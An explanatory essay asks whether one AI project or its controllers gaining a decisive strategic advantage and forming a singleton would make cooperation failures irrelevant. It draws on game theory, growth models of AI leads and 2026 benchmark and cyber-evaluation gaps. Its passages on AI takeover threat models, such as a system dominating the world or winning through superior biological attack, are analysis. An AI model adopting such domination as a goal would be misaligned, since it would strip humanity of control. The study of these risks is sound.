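# One dominant AI or many: whether a decisive strategic advantage makes cooperation problems irrelevant

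## What do "singleton", "decisive strategic advantage" and "social dilemma" mean?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder dominate the whole world. The definition comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines that think far better than people do, in which he asked whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. Later writers have asked the same about companies and states.

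Many of the dangers people associate with advanced AI arise only between two or more powerful parties. They include arms races, wars, threats, and safety work skipped because a rival is close behind. If one AI system, or the group controlling it, took over the world, there might be nobody left to race or fight, and efforts to prevent conflict among many AI systems might be wasted. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

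### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

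Examples of singletons vary widely, and the definition doesn't mention AI, conquest or tyranny. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine would be one if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world.

Other examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them as one agency. He also imagines a moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people live by the code and can check on one another, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code can spread until everyone follows it. If it prescribes enough to make the whole world act in a coordinated, goal-directed way, the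 result is also a singleton.

Like a liberal democracy, a singleton could contain a wide variety of independent agents who pursue their own goals, and those agents or their elected representatives could decide what it does. A machine in the top position might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost unnoticeable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must be rigid and micromanage like a large bureaucracy. A world with one decision-maker at the top can therefore still have billions of decision-makers below it, any two of whom may have reasons to cheat each other.

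The definition also depends on distance. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

Writers on AI often use the looser term *polarity*, meaning the number of great powers in a system. A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant power, and a multipolar outcome is one shaped by two or more powers that cannot dominate each other. A unipolar outcome differs from a singleton, and either can exist without the other. A state could outclass every other state for decades and still be unable to stop them from arming or running their own affairs, which would make the world unipolar but not a singleton. If a hundred roughly equal states handed real authority to a common government, the result would be a singleton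 even though no state had ever dominated the rest.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A singleton is a kind of world order, while a decisive strategic advantage is an ability that a particular party has and may or may not use. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) therefore splits Bostrom's question into whether a project will attain the advantage and whether it will then use the advantage to make a singleton.

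A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and what it requires changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might be far from sufficient today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy. A state with enough missiles to flatten every foreign city can make serious threats, but it does not rule its targets if they can strike back. The holder of a decisive advantage may have to be safe against every existing form of attack and against future ones too.

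Great capability does not guarantee such an advantage either. Grace describes a case in which the copies of one AI program together far surpass the joint efforts of the rest of humanity. If those copies work for thousands of owners with different aims, they do not form a strategic unit, and nobody has gained the power to take over. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. For instance, a company might sell versions of its system to various organisations, each of which adapts its copy to its own goals. The company's AI would in a sense be everywhere, but much the same people as before would make the decisions.

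A more recent definition adds a condition about time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, follow forthcoming work by Coates in defining a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely". Bostrom does not specify how long the position must last. Suppose that for three years a country could conquer the world, after which its rivals would catch up. It would have a decisive advantage for those three years under Bostrom's definition, but never under the newer one unless it could use that time to make its position permanent. Patell and Guest do not quite keep to their own definition, since they later discuss adversaries who expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary, which the definition rules out. Bostrom's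 definition is better for judging the argument about cooperation because it leaves open whether a party that gets ahead stays ahead.

Having a decisive advantage, using it and ruling a singleton are three different things, though discussions often conflate them. The years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, illustrate the difference. One reader commenting on Grace's summary suggested that the United States may have been able to dominate the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Whichever reader was right, the United States did not attempt the conquest, and no singleton followed.

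Patell and Guest's paper rests on the same distinction between having an advantage and using it. They define "trampling" as the United States exploiting an AI-enabled advantage to undermine another country's survival, and they ask how it could credibly promise not to do this. That promise would make no sense if having the advantage already meant using it. The holder could also use its advantage in a limited way, for example by wrecking one rival's weapons programme and extracting a treaty, while leaving dozens of sovereign states in place. Some of Bostrom's singletons, such as the universal moral code, could arise without anyone ever having a decisive advantage.

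### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each has a reason not to cooperate, or to "defect". The formal version used below comes from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among advanced AI systems.

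Take two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Four payoffs describe the game, and their customary letters, as *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* explains, come from the prisoner's dilemma. *R* is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and *P* is the punishment each gets when both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets *T*, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. Following earlier work by Macy and Flache, Clifton counts the game as a social dilemma if the payoffs meet these conditions:

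- *R* > *P*: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- *R* > *S*: a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*: steady cooperation pays the pair more than an arrangement in which one exploits the other, even if they take turns.
- *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*, or both: a player has some reason to defect.

Clifton calls the two possible reasons to defect greed and fear. *Greed* is *T* − *R*, what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates. *Fear* is *P* − *S*, what a player avoids losing by defecting against someone who defects. At least one of them must be positive in a social dilemma.

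The prisoner's dilemma has both. Suppose two states must each choose to hold back from an arms build-up (cooperate) or to build (defect). With the numbers in Clifton's agenda, each state gets −1 if both hold back and −2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

Each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. Building yields 0 rather than −1 if the rival holds back, and −2 rather than −3 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and end up with −2, although each would have got −1 if both had held back. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes mutual building a *Nash equilibrium*, and it is the only one in this game. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because a state that fully believes its rival's promise still gains a point by building.

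In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch smaller prey alone. Each does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so neither has a greedy reason to defect. But a hunter who doubts the other's cooperation will go after the smaller prey, and both can get stuck hunting alone.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Greed tempts both to drive on, but if neither swerves in time, they crash, which is the worst result for each.

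| Game | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Greed (*T* − *R*) | Fear (*P* − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 | −9 |

The numbers are Clifton's. (Strictly, the Chicken numbers miss the condition 2*R* > *T* + *S*, since both sides equal zero. Any slightly smaller temptation would repair that.)

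Researchers have also applied social dilemmas to problems with many participants, such as pollution and the overuse of a common resource. Games this simple leave out much of what happens between real powers, which hide their strength, negotiate for months and spy on each other. Clifton therefore treats social dilemmas as one kind of cooperation failure, alongside others such as destructive conflict and coercion. The claim that a single winner would make cooperation problems irrelevant usually covers all of these kinds.

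### The claim, step by step

Set out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. Some AI system, or the group that controls one, will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It will use that advantage to form a singleton.
3. A singleton has no peers and can make everyone beneath it cooperate.
4. So social dilemmas among many powerful agents do not matter.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view close to the first half of the argument, which it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, whoever first builds an artificial superintelligence could use the resulting advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force, which would make its dominance permanent. The argument depends on a stronger claim than the doctrine as described there, namely that a winner *will* do this, not just that it *could*.

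Clifton gives a more careful version, in which a unipolar outcome seems at first sight better for reducing cooperation failures because a single dominant actor makes conflict less likely, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". Clifton adds that the matter is probably less simple, and cites a long dispute in international relations over which distributions of power are safest. The claim is about how likely conflict is. It does not imply that conflict among many agents is irrelevant, and Clifton makes it when introducing a research agenda on that kind of conflict.

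Step 3 is the easiest to defend. If an authority above the two states in the earlier example detects every build-up and fines the builder 2 points, building against a rival that holds back yields −2 instead of 0, and building against a builder yields −4 instead of −2. Holding back still yields −1 and −3, so it is now the better choice in both cases. Greed and fear have each dropped from 1 to −1, and the dilemma is gone. Any fine above 1 point would work, provided the authority can see who is building and can collect the fine.

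A singleton has that kind of power more or less by definition. Bostrom writes that all possible singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races. Grace includes the same property when she states the 2014 definition. A world government that could not stop an arms race between its own provinces would therefore not be a singleton, so it would not be a counterexample to step 3. The definition does not settle whether a singleton would choose to use this ability, or whether it would bother with dilemmas too small to count as global.

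So the argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 2, which are claims about the world. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Step 2 requires the holder to act on its advantage and succeed. Someone who gives even odds to step 1, and even odds to step 2 if step 1 comes true, should give a singleton by this route only a one in four chance.

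Even if both steps hold, dilemmas could survive in three places: before the victory, inside the singleton and beyond its reach.

Clifton's qualification allows for dilemmas before the victory, and Patell and Guest show why that period could be dangerous. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may be tempted to attack first, and may accept the risk of nuclear war to survive. That expectation could start a war even if it is wrong, and even if such an advantage is technically impossible.

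Inside a singleton, the many independent agents that Bostrom describes would still trade, compete and quarrel, and those at the top might quarrel too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises this last possibility for states when it suggests that a country that wins an AI race may not be able to keep itself stable afterwards.

Space colonies, alien civilisations or other singletons might exist beyond the reach of a power that rules the Earth. If any of them could threaten that power, it would have peers, and the world order it heads would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

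## When does a lead in AI grow, and when does it shrink?

A party has to get far ahead of everyone else to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leads of a few months to a few years are common in technology, and they are not enough by themselves for anyone to take over the world. Once AI starts to improve very quickly, a lead of that size might matter much more, or it might disappear.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends partly on how one measures it. One can measure it in time, as the months until the follower reaches the leader's present level, or in capability, as a ratio, such as twice as capable. A lead can hold steady by one measure while it grows or shrinks by the other.

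### A takeoff shorter than the gap

In his case for a single winner, Bostrom compares the gap between projects with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades, according to *The Intelligence Explosion*, an online summary of his argument.

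Suppose two projects are four months apart and a takeoff lasts one week. The first project then has the only superintelligent system for almost four months before the second project's takeoff begins. In that time, it may be able to prevent the second project from ever building one. If a takeoff lasts three years instead, the second project's takeoff begins when the first is only a ninth of the way through, and the two overlap for the next 32 months.

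In the same summary, experts gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would arrive within 30 years. They answered more than a decade ago, but they put most of the probability on takeoffs much longer than a typical lead.

Bostrom thought a single winner was possible in slower takeoffs too. According to Grace's summary of a chapter of his book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), he expected progress to speed up sharply after a *crossover* point, when the system's own work starts to contribute more to its improvement than outsiders do. A leader that reaches this point first could pull away "even if the takeoff is not fast". Grace adds a qualification in the discussion under her summary. She notes that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the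 world is improving at a similar speed.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in that discussion, agreed that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His doubt was partly about size. The participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. One participant thought this was too high, because a project might only need to overpower the world's armies rather than its whole economy. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase in productivity would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

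### Three growth curves

Comparing the takeoff with the gap gives a clear answer only when one is much longer than the other. A simple growth equation covers the cases in between:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^β

Here *A* is the leader's capability, *t* is time and *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent β (beta) sets how strongly existing capability feeds back into further progress. The follower moves along the same curve *L* months later, so its capability today equals the leader's *L* months ago. The lead in time therefore stays at *L*, but the ratio of their capabilities can change.

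If β = 1, growth is exponential, so capability doubles every *D* months, however high it already is. A leader *L* months ahead has doubled its capability *L*/*D* more times than the follower, so it is always 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable, even though the absolute gap keeps growing.

If β = 2, growth is superexponential, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The leader's capability is *A* = 1/(*c*(*T* − *t*)), where *T* is the date at which the formula gives an infinite value. The follower's capability is 1/(*c*(*T* − *t* + *L*)). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*), which rises without limit as *t* approaches *T*.

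If β = 0, capability grows by the same amount, *c*, every month. If both start from zero and the follower starts *L* months later, the leader has *ct* after *t* months and the follower has *c*(*t* − *L*). The ratio, *t*/(*t* − *L*), falls towards 1 because a four-month head start becomes a smaller share of the time elapsed.

With a lead of four months, the three curves give these ratios:

| Growth | Ratio of leader to follower | With *L* = 4 months |
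|---|---|---|
| Linear (β = 0) | *t*/(*t* − *L*) | 1.5 after one year, 1.2 after two, 1.07 after five |
| Exponential (β = 1) | 2^(*L*/*D*) | always 1.26 if capability doubles yearly, always 2 if it doubles every four months |
| Superexponential (β = 2) | 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*) | 1.33 a year before *T*, 2 four months before, 5 one month before |

Even the superexponential ratios are much smaller than the 10,000-fold increase in the reading group's estimate. Under exponential growth, a four-month lead yields a ratio of 10,000 only if capability doubles about every nine days. With β = 2, the ratio reaches 10,000 less than 20 minutes before *T*, which is too close to *T* for the formula to be trusted.

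No real quantity becomes infinite. Chips, electricity and time for experiments run short, and researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose growth follows the superexponential curve until one month before *T* and then hits a ceiling. The leader is then five times as capable as the follower, but it has stopped improving while the follower is still improving. Two months later the ratio is down to 3, and two months after that the follower has caught up, so the leader has only a few months to use its advantage.

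The ratios in the table cannot show how large a lead would be enough for a decisive advantage, because they treat capability as a single number. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, a blog post on AI risk, argues that earlier writers concentrated on very fast takeoffs because an AI that far outclassed people at everything would obviously be able to defeat them. A small edge in the right area might be enough. An AI that was better at biological attack than people were at defence, and moderately good at logistics and production, could have a decisive advantage even if it were unremarkable at other things.

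### When rivals share most of their ideas

The growth curves also assume the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, companies publish research, sell products that others can copy, and lose staff and secrets to competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, tried to work out whether a leader could still get far enough ahead, and later decided his first answer was wrong.

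That first answer came from Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which replies to people who thought gradual progress ruled out a single winner. He accepted Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

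He starts from military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He measures the gap in chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Warships changed even faster, and by 1860 iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. He concludes that a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world, and that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

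Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. No state got 30 years ahead. He thought an AI project would keep its secrets better, because one organisation leaks less than a whole economy and would need to keep them for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still took another four years to build its own bomb. He also expected investors or governments to support a leader that kept its best work to itself. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, had already gone years without a profit.

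In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner is a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales halve its lead midway through the takeoff. He equates the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. But at a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he considers sufficient.

He later explained a more serious mistake in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

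He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating one after the other down a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead when both reach the motorway. This is the case where each project keeps all its ideas to itself. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and 90% come from public research, it is as if a strong wind blowing equally on both cars supplied 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically as the cars speed up.

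In a hypothetical example, a follower knows 1,000 ideas, all of them public, and learns 100 more each year. The leader knows the same 1,000 plus 300 secret ones, so the follower is three years behind at its current pace. Later, the follower knows 10,000 public ideas and learns 1,000 a year, while the leader knows the same 10,000 plus 400 secret ones. The leader is now further ahead in ideas, but the follower needs less than five months to catch up. The ratio of the leader's ideas to the follower's has also fallen, from 1.3 to 1.04.

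If the leader produces only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the 20th century. Kokotajlo thought this overturned his main argument and supported nearly the opposite conclusion.

One reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo granted that this might be a better model. In the invented example, the leader's 400 secrets could still include a way to disable its rivals' defences, in which case it would hardly matter that they amounted to only 4% of what everyone else knew. The 4% is the relevant figure if domination instead requires being better at most things.

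Kokotajlo still thought a single winner was possible. He thought that leaks and spying might speed up less than research, because they depend on people and institutions, though he was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect of shared progress. A takeoff could also be uneven. If one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. That company would owe less of its acceleration to shared progress. The 30% figure is his judgement rather than a result of the model. Christiano found it plausible that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

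### Diffusion against feedback

The wind in Kokotajlo's comparison is a form of *diffusion*, the spread of a leader's technology to others. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sets diffusion against the forces that widen a gap. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Once any temporary head start has faded, and as long as neither side is short of hardware, the gaps between them change like this (with some of the symbols simplified):

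d*G*/d*t* = *pG* + *bZ*

d*Z*/d*t* = *qZ* + *sG*

*G* is the gap in the quality of the two blocs' technology, and *Z* is the gap in how widely they use AI. Both are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal.

The number *p* is the rate at which a technology gap, *G*, grows or shrinks by itself. If *p* is negative, diffusion closes the gap. In Sytsma's example, *p* is −0.14 a year, so *G* halves about every five years. Because *G* is a logarithm, a leader whose technology is four times as good as a rival's would be twice as good after five years and about 1.4 times as good after ten. If *p* is positive, the gap widens because the leader uses its better technology to build still better technology. This case corresponds to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

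The other terms allow a lead to grow without an intelligence explosion. Wider use of AI yields data and experience that improve the technology (*b*), and better technology encourages wider use (*s*). Diffusion (*p*) and the tendency of differences in use to even out (*q*) work against this loop. When *p* and *q* are both negative, the gaps grow if *bs* is greater than *pq*.

If *p* = −0.14, *q* = −0.2 and *b* = *s* = 0.2 (all but the first number are invented), then *bs* is 0.04 and *pq* is 0.028. Because *bs* is larger, the leader pulls away even though each gap would close on its own. But in the long run the gaps grow by only about 3% a year, and a leader with technology 1.5 times as good would need more than 20 years to become 2.25 times as good. Such a slow-growing lead is a poor basis for taking over the world, since the follower has decades to respond.

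A shortage of chips and data centres changes the result, because it limits how widely the leader can use what it has developed. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, which brings more use, more learning and more income. If it reinvests enough, the shortage protects its lead by holding back the poorer follower.

Sytsma's equations keep the strength of each force constant. In reality, a follower might try harder or find more to copy as it fell further behind. Sytsma notes that the gap could then level off at a very large size. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners keep control of it.

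### Can software progress accelerate on its own?

An intelligence explosion would be the quickest way for a lead to grow. Building chip factories and power stations takes years, so a sudden acceleration would have to come mostly from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods and data. If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed number of chips, better software would let those chips do more research, which would improve the software further. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

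Researchers weigh these effects against each other using *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growth in research more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

If software efficiency *A* rises as total research to the power *r*, and AI systems add to that total at a rate proportional to *A*, then β in the growth equation equals 2 − 1/*r*. An *r* of 0.5 gives linear growth, and an *r* of 1 gives exponential growth. As *r* becomes very large, β approaches 2.

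Small differences around 1 have large effects on a lead. The table tracks a leader that starts four months ahead, when its next doubling of software efficiency will take four months. It ends after ten doublings, when the leader's software is about 1,000 times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Ratio to follower at the start | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
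| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | about 8 years | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 1 | as long as the last | about 3 years | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 11% less time than the last | about 2 years | 1.9 | 6 |

The best available estimates do not show which row is right. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article on the EA Forum, presents estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, which makes a software intelligence explosion hard to rule out, but the estimates are very uncertain and include values on both sides of 1. According to the article, researchers also have only very imperfect measures of the two things they need to estimate *r*, which are how much effort went into AI research and how much software improved as a result.

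Past progress is also hard to interpret because software has improved while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown rapidly. If steady gains required fast-growing inputs, they might slow once the supply of chips stopped growing.

Sceptics also object that research needs computing power as well as ideas. A thousand times as many AI researchers would still have to share the same chips to run their experiments, and many might spend their time waiting. Suppose doubling software efficiency multiplies useful research by only about 1.4, the square root of 2. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, a much higher threshold.

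Better software may ease this shortage by letting researchers run an experiment on fewer chips or learn as much from a smaller one. If the computing power needed for each experiment falls as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the threshold stays at 1. But some experiments may have to be large, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one. It is hard to tell from past progress which of these is right, since the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. An experiment that gave research teams different amounts of computing power and compared their progress would be more informative.

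### How short the doubling time must be

To become overwhelming, a lead must also last much longer than the doubling time of self-improvement. A leader whose capability doubles once during its lead becomes twice as capable as the follower, while ten doublings make it about 1,000 times as capable. With a four-month lead, the leader would become 16 times as capable if it doubled monthly and about 400 times if it doubled every two weeks. With a one-month lead, doubling every two weeks would make it only about 4 times as capable.

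Training makes such short doubling times hard to achieve. If each improvement requires a new model that takes three to six months to train, a company four months ahead is roughly one model ahead. It could think of better algorithms within hours but would still have to wait months for a model that uses them, while its follower trained a model of its own.

Some improvements don't require a new model. An AI system could rewrite the tools and programs around it in days, or learn new skills while it works, as people do. But smaller improvements have to come more often to add up to as much. A leader that improves by 10% every week becomes about five times as capable in four months, while one that improves by 10% every month becomes less than 50% more capable.

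The leader also needs time to turn its capability into power over its rivals. If that takes three months, a leader with a four-month lead has only one month left for self-improvement. To become 16 times as capable in that month, it would have to double its capability about once a week.

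## How far ahead are the leading AI developers now?

In 2026, the leading AI developers were weeks or months apart. The published estimates of the gap come from *benchmarks* (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and mostly cover models that outsiders can use.

### The leading American companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, first place had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model held first place for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for a little over three months.

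Some of these changes were probably companies replacing their own best models. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes from one company to another since March 2023.

The scores also give a rough idea of how far apart the companies are. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into months. The table does this for models that seven developers had released by late May 2026, using Epoch AI's scores.

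| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 7 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8 |

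Each score could be wrong by several points, so the four American companies may actually rank in a different order. A company seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to outpace its closest competitor, and in May 2026 that competitor was another American company two or three months behind.

The length of task that AI systems can complete on their own doubles every four months, according to Globaia. At that rate, a company with a four-month lead has a system that can handle tasks twice as long as its competitor's can, and a company with an eight-month lead has one that can handle tasks four times as long. Handling tasks twice as long doesn't mean that the company is twice as strong in any other way.

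### Open-weight models

Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it. Studies of open-weight models therefore provide some evidence about Chinese models.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. To allow for chance, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

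That test favors the follower. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in capability was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by about the same amount, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Four months is therefore near the low end of the estimates that the same data support.

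Another index gave an even shorter lag. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones, and all the figures above are backward-looking. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to become as good as the leader is now, and it has to be forecast. For example, a follower that is seven months behind but improves at half the leader's speed will need 14 months. The forward-looking gap matters more for anyone trying to take over the world, because it determines how long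 they have to act.

### The United States and China

Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind over that period, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reached a similar figure by another method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which covered hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

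On CAISI's ability scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's self-reported results suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI works for one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its tests beforehand and reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science questions.

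*How far behind are open models?*, a separate comparison of public and private benchmarks, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also found that private benchmarks might overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the models may perform worse there.

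Some reports nevertheless describe the race as almost tied. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) says that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between the US and China "effectively closed" because the best American model led by 2.7% in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench.

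One model can be far ahead of another even when their test scores differ by only a small percentage. CAISI put GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro months apart overall, but both scored 96% on one mathematics competition in its tests, which was too easy for them to distinguish the two.

Among regularly measured AI abilities, hacking is the most relevant to taking over the world. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

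That same month, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents Kimi K3's results as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

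Five days after that article, AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that Kimi K3 was still behind the best American models at hacking, although it had caught up on some public benchmarks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. A second test asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

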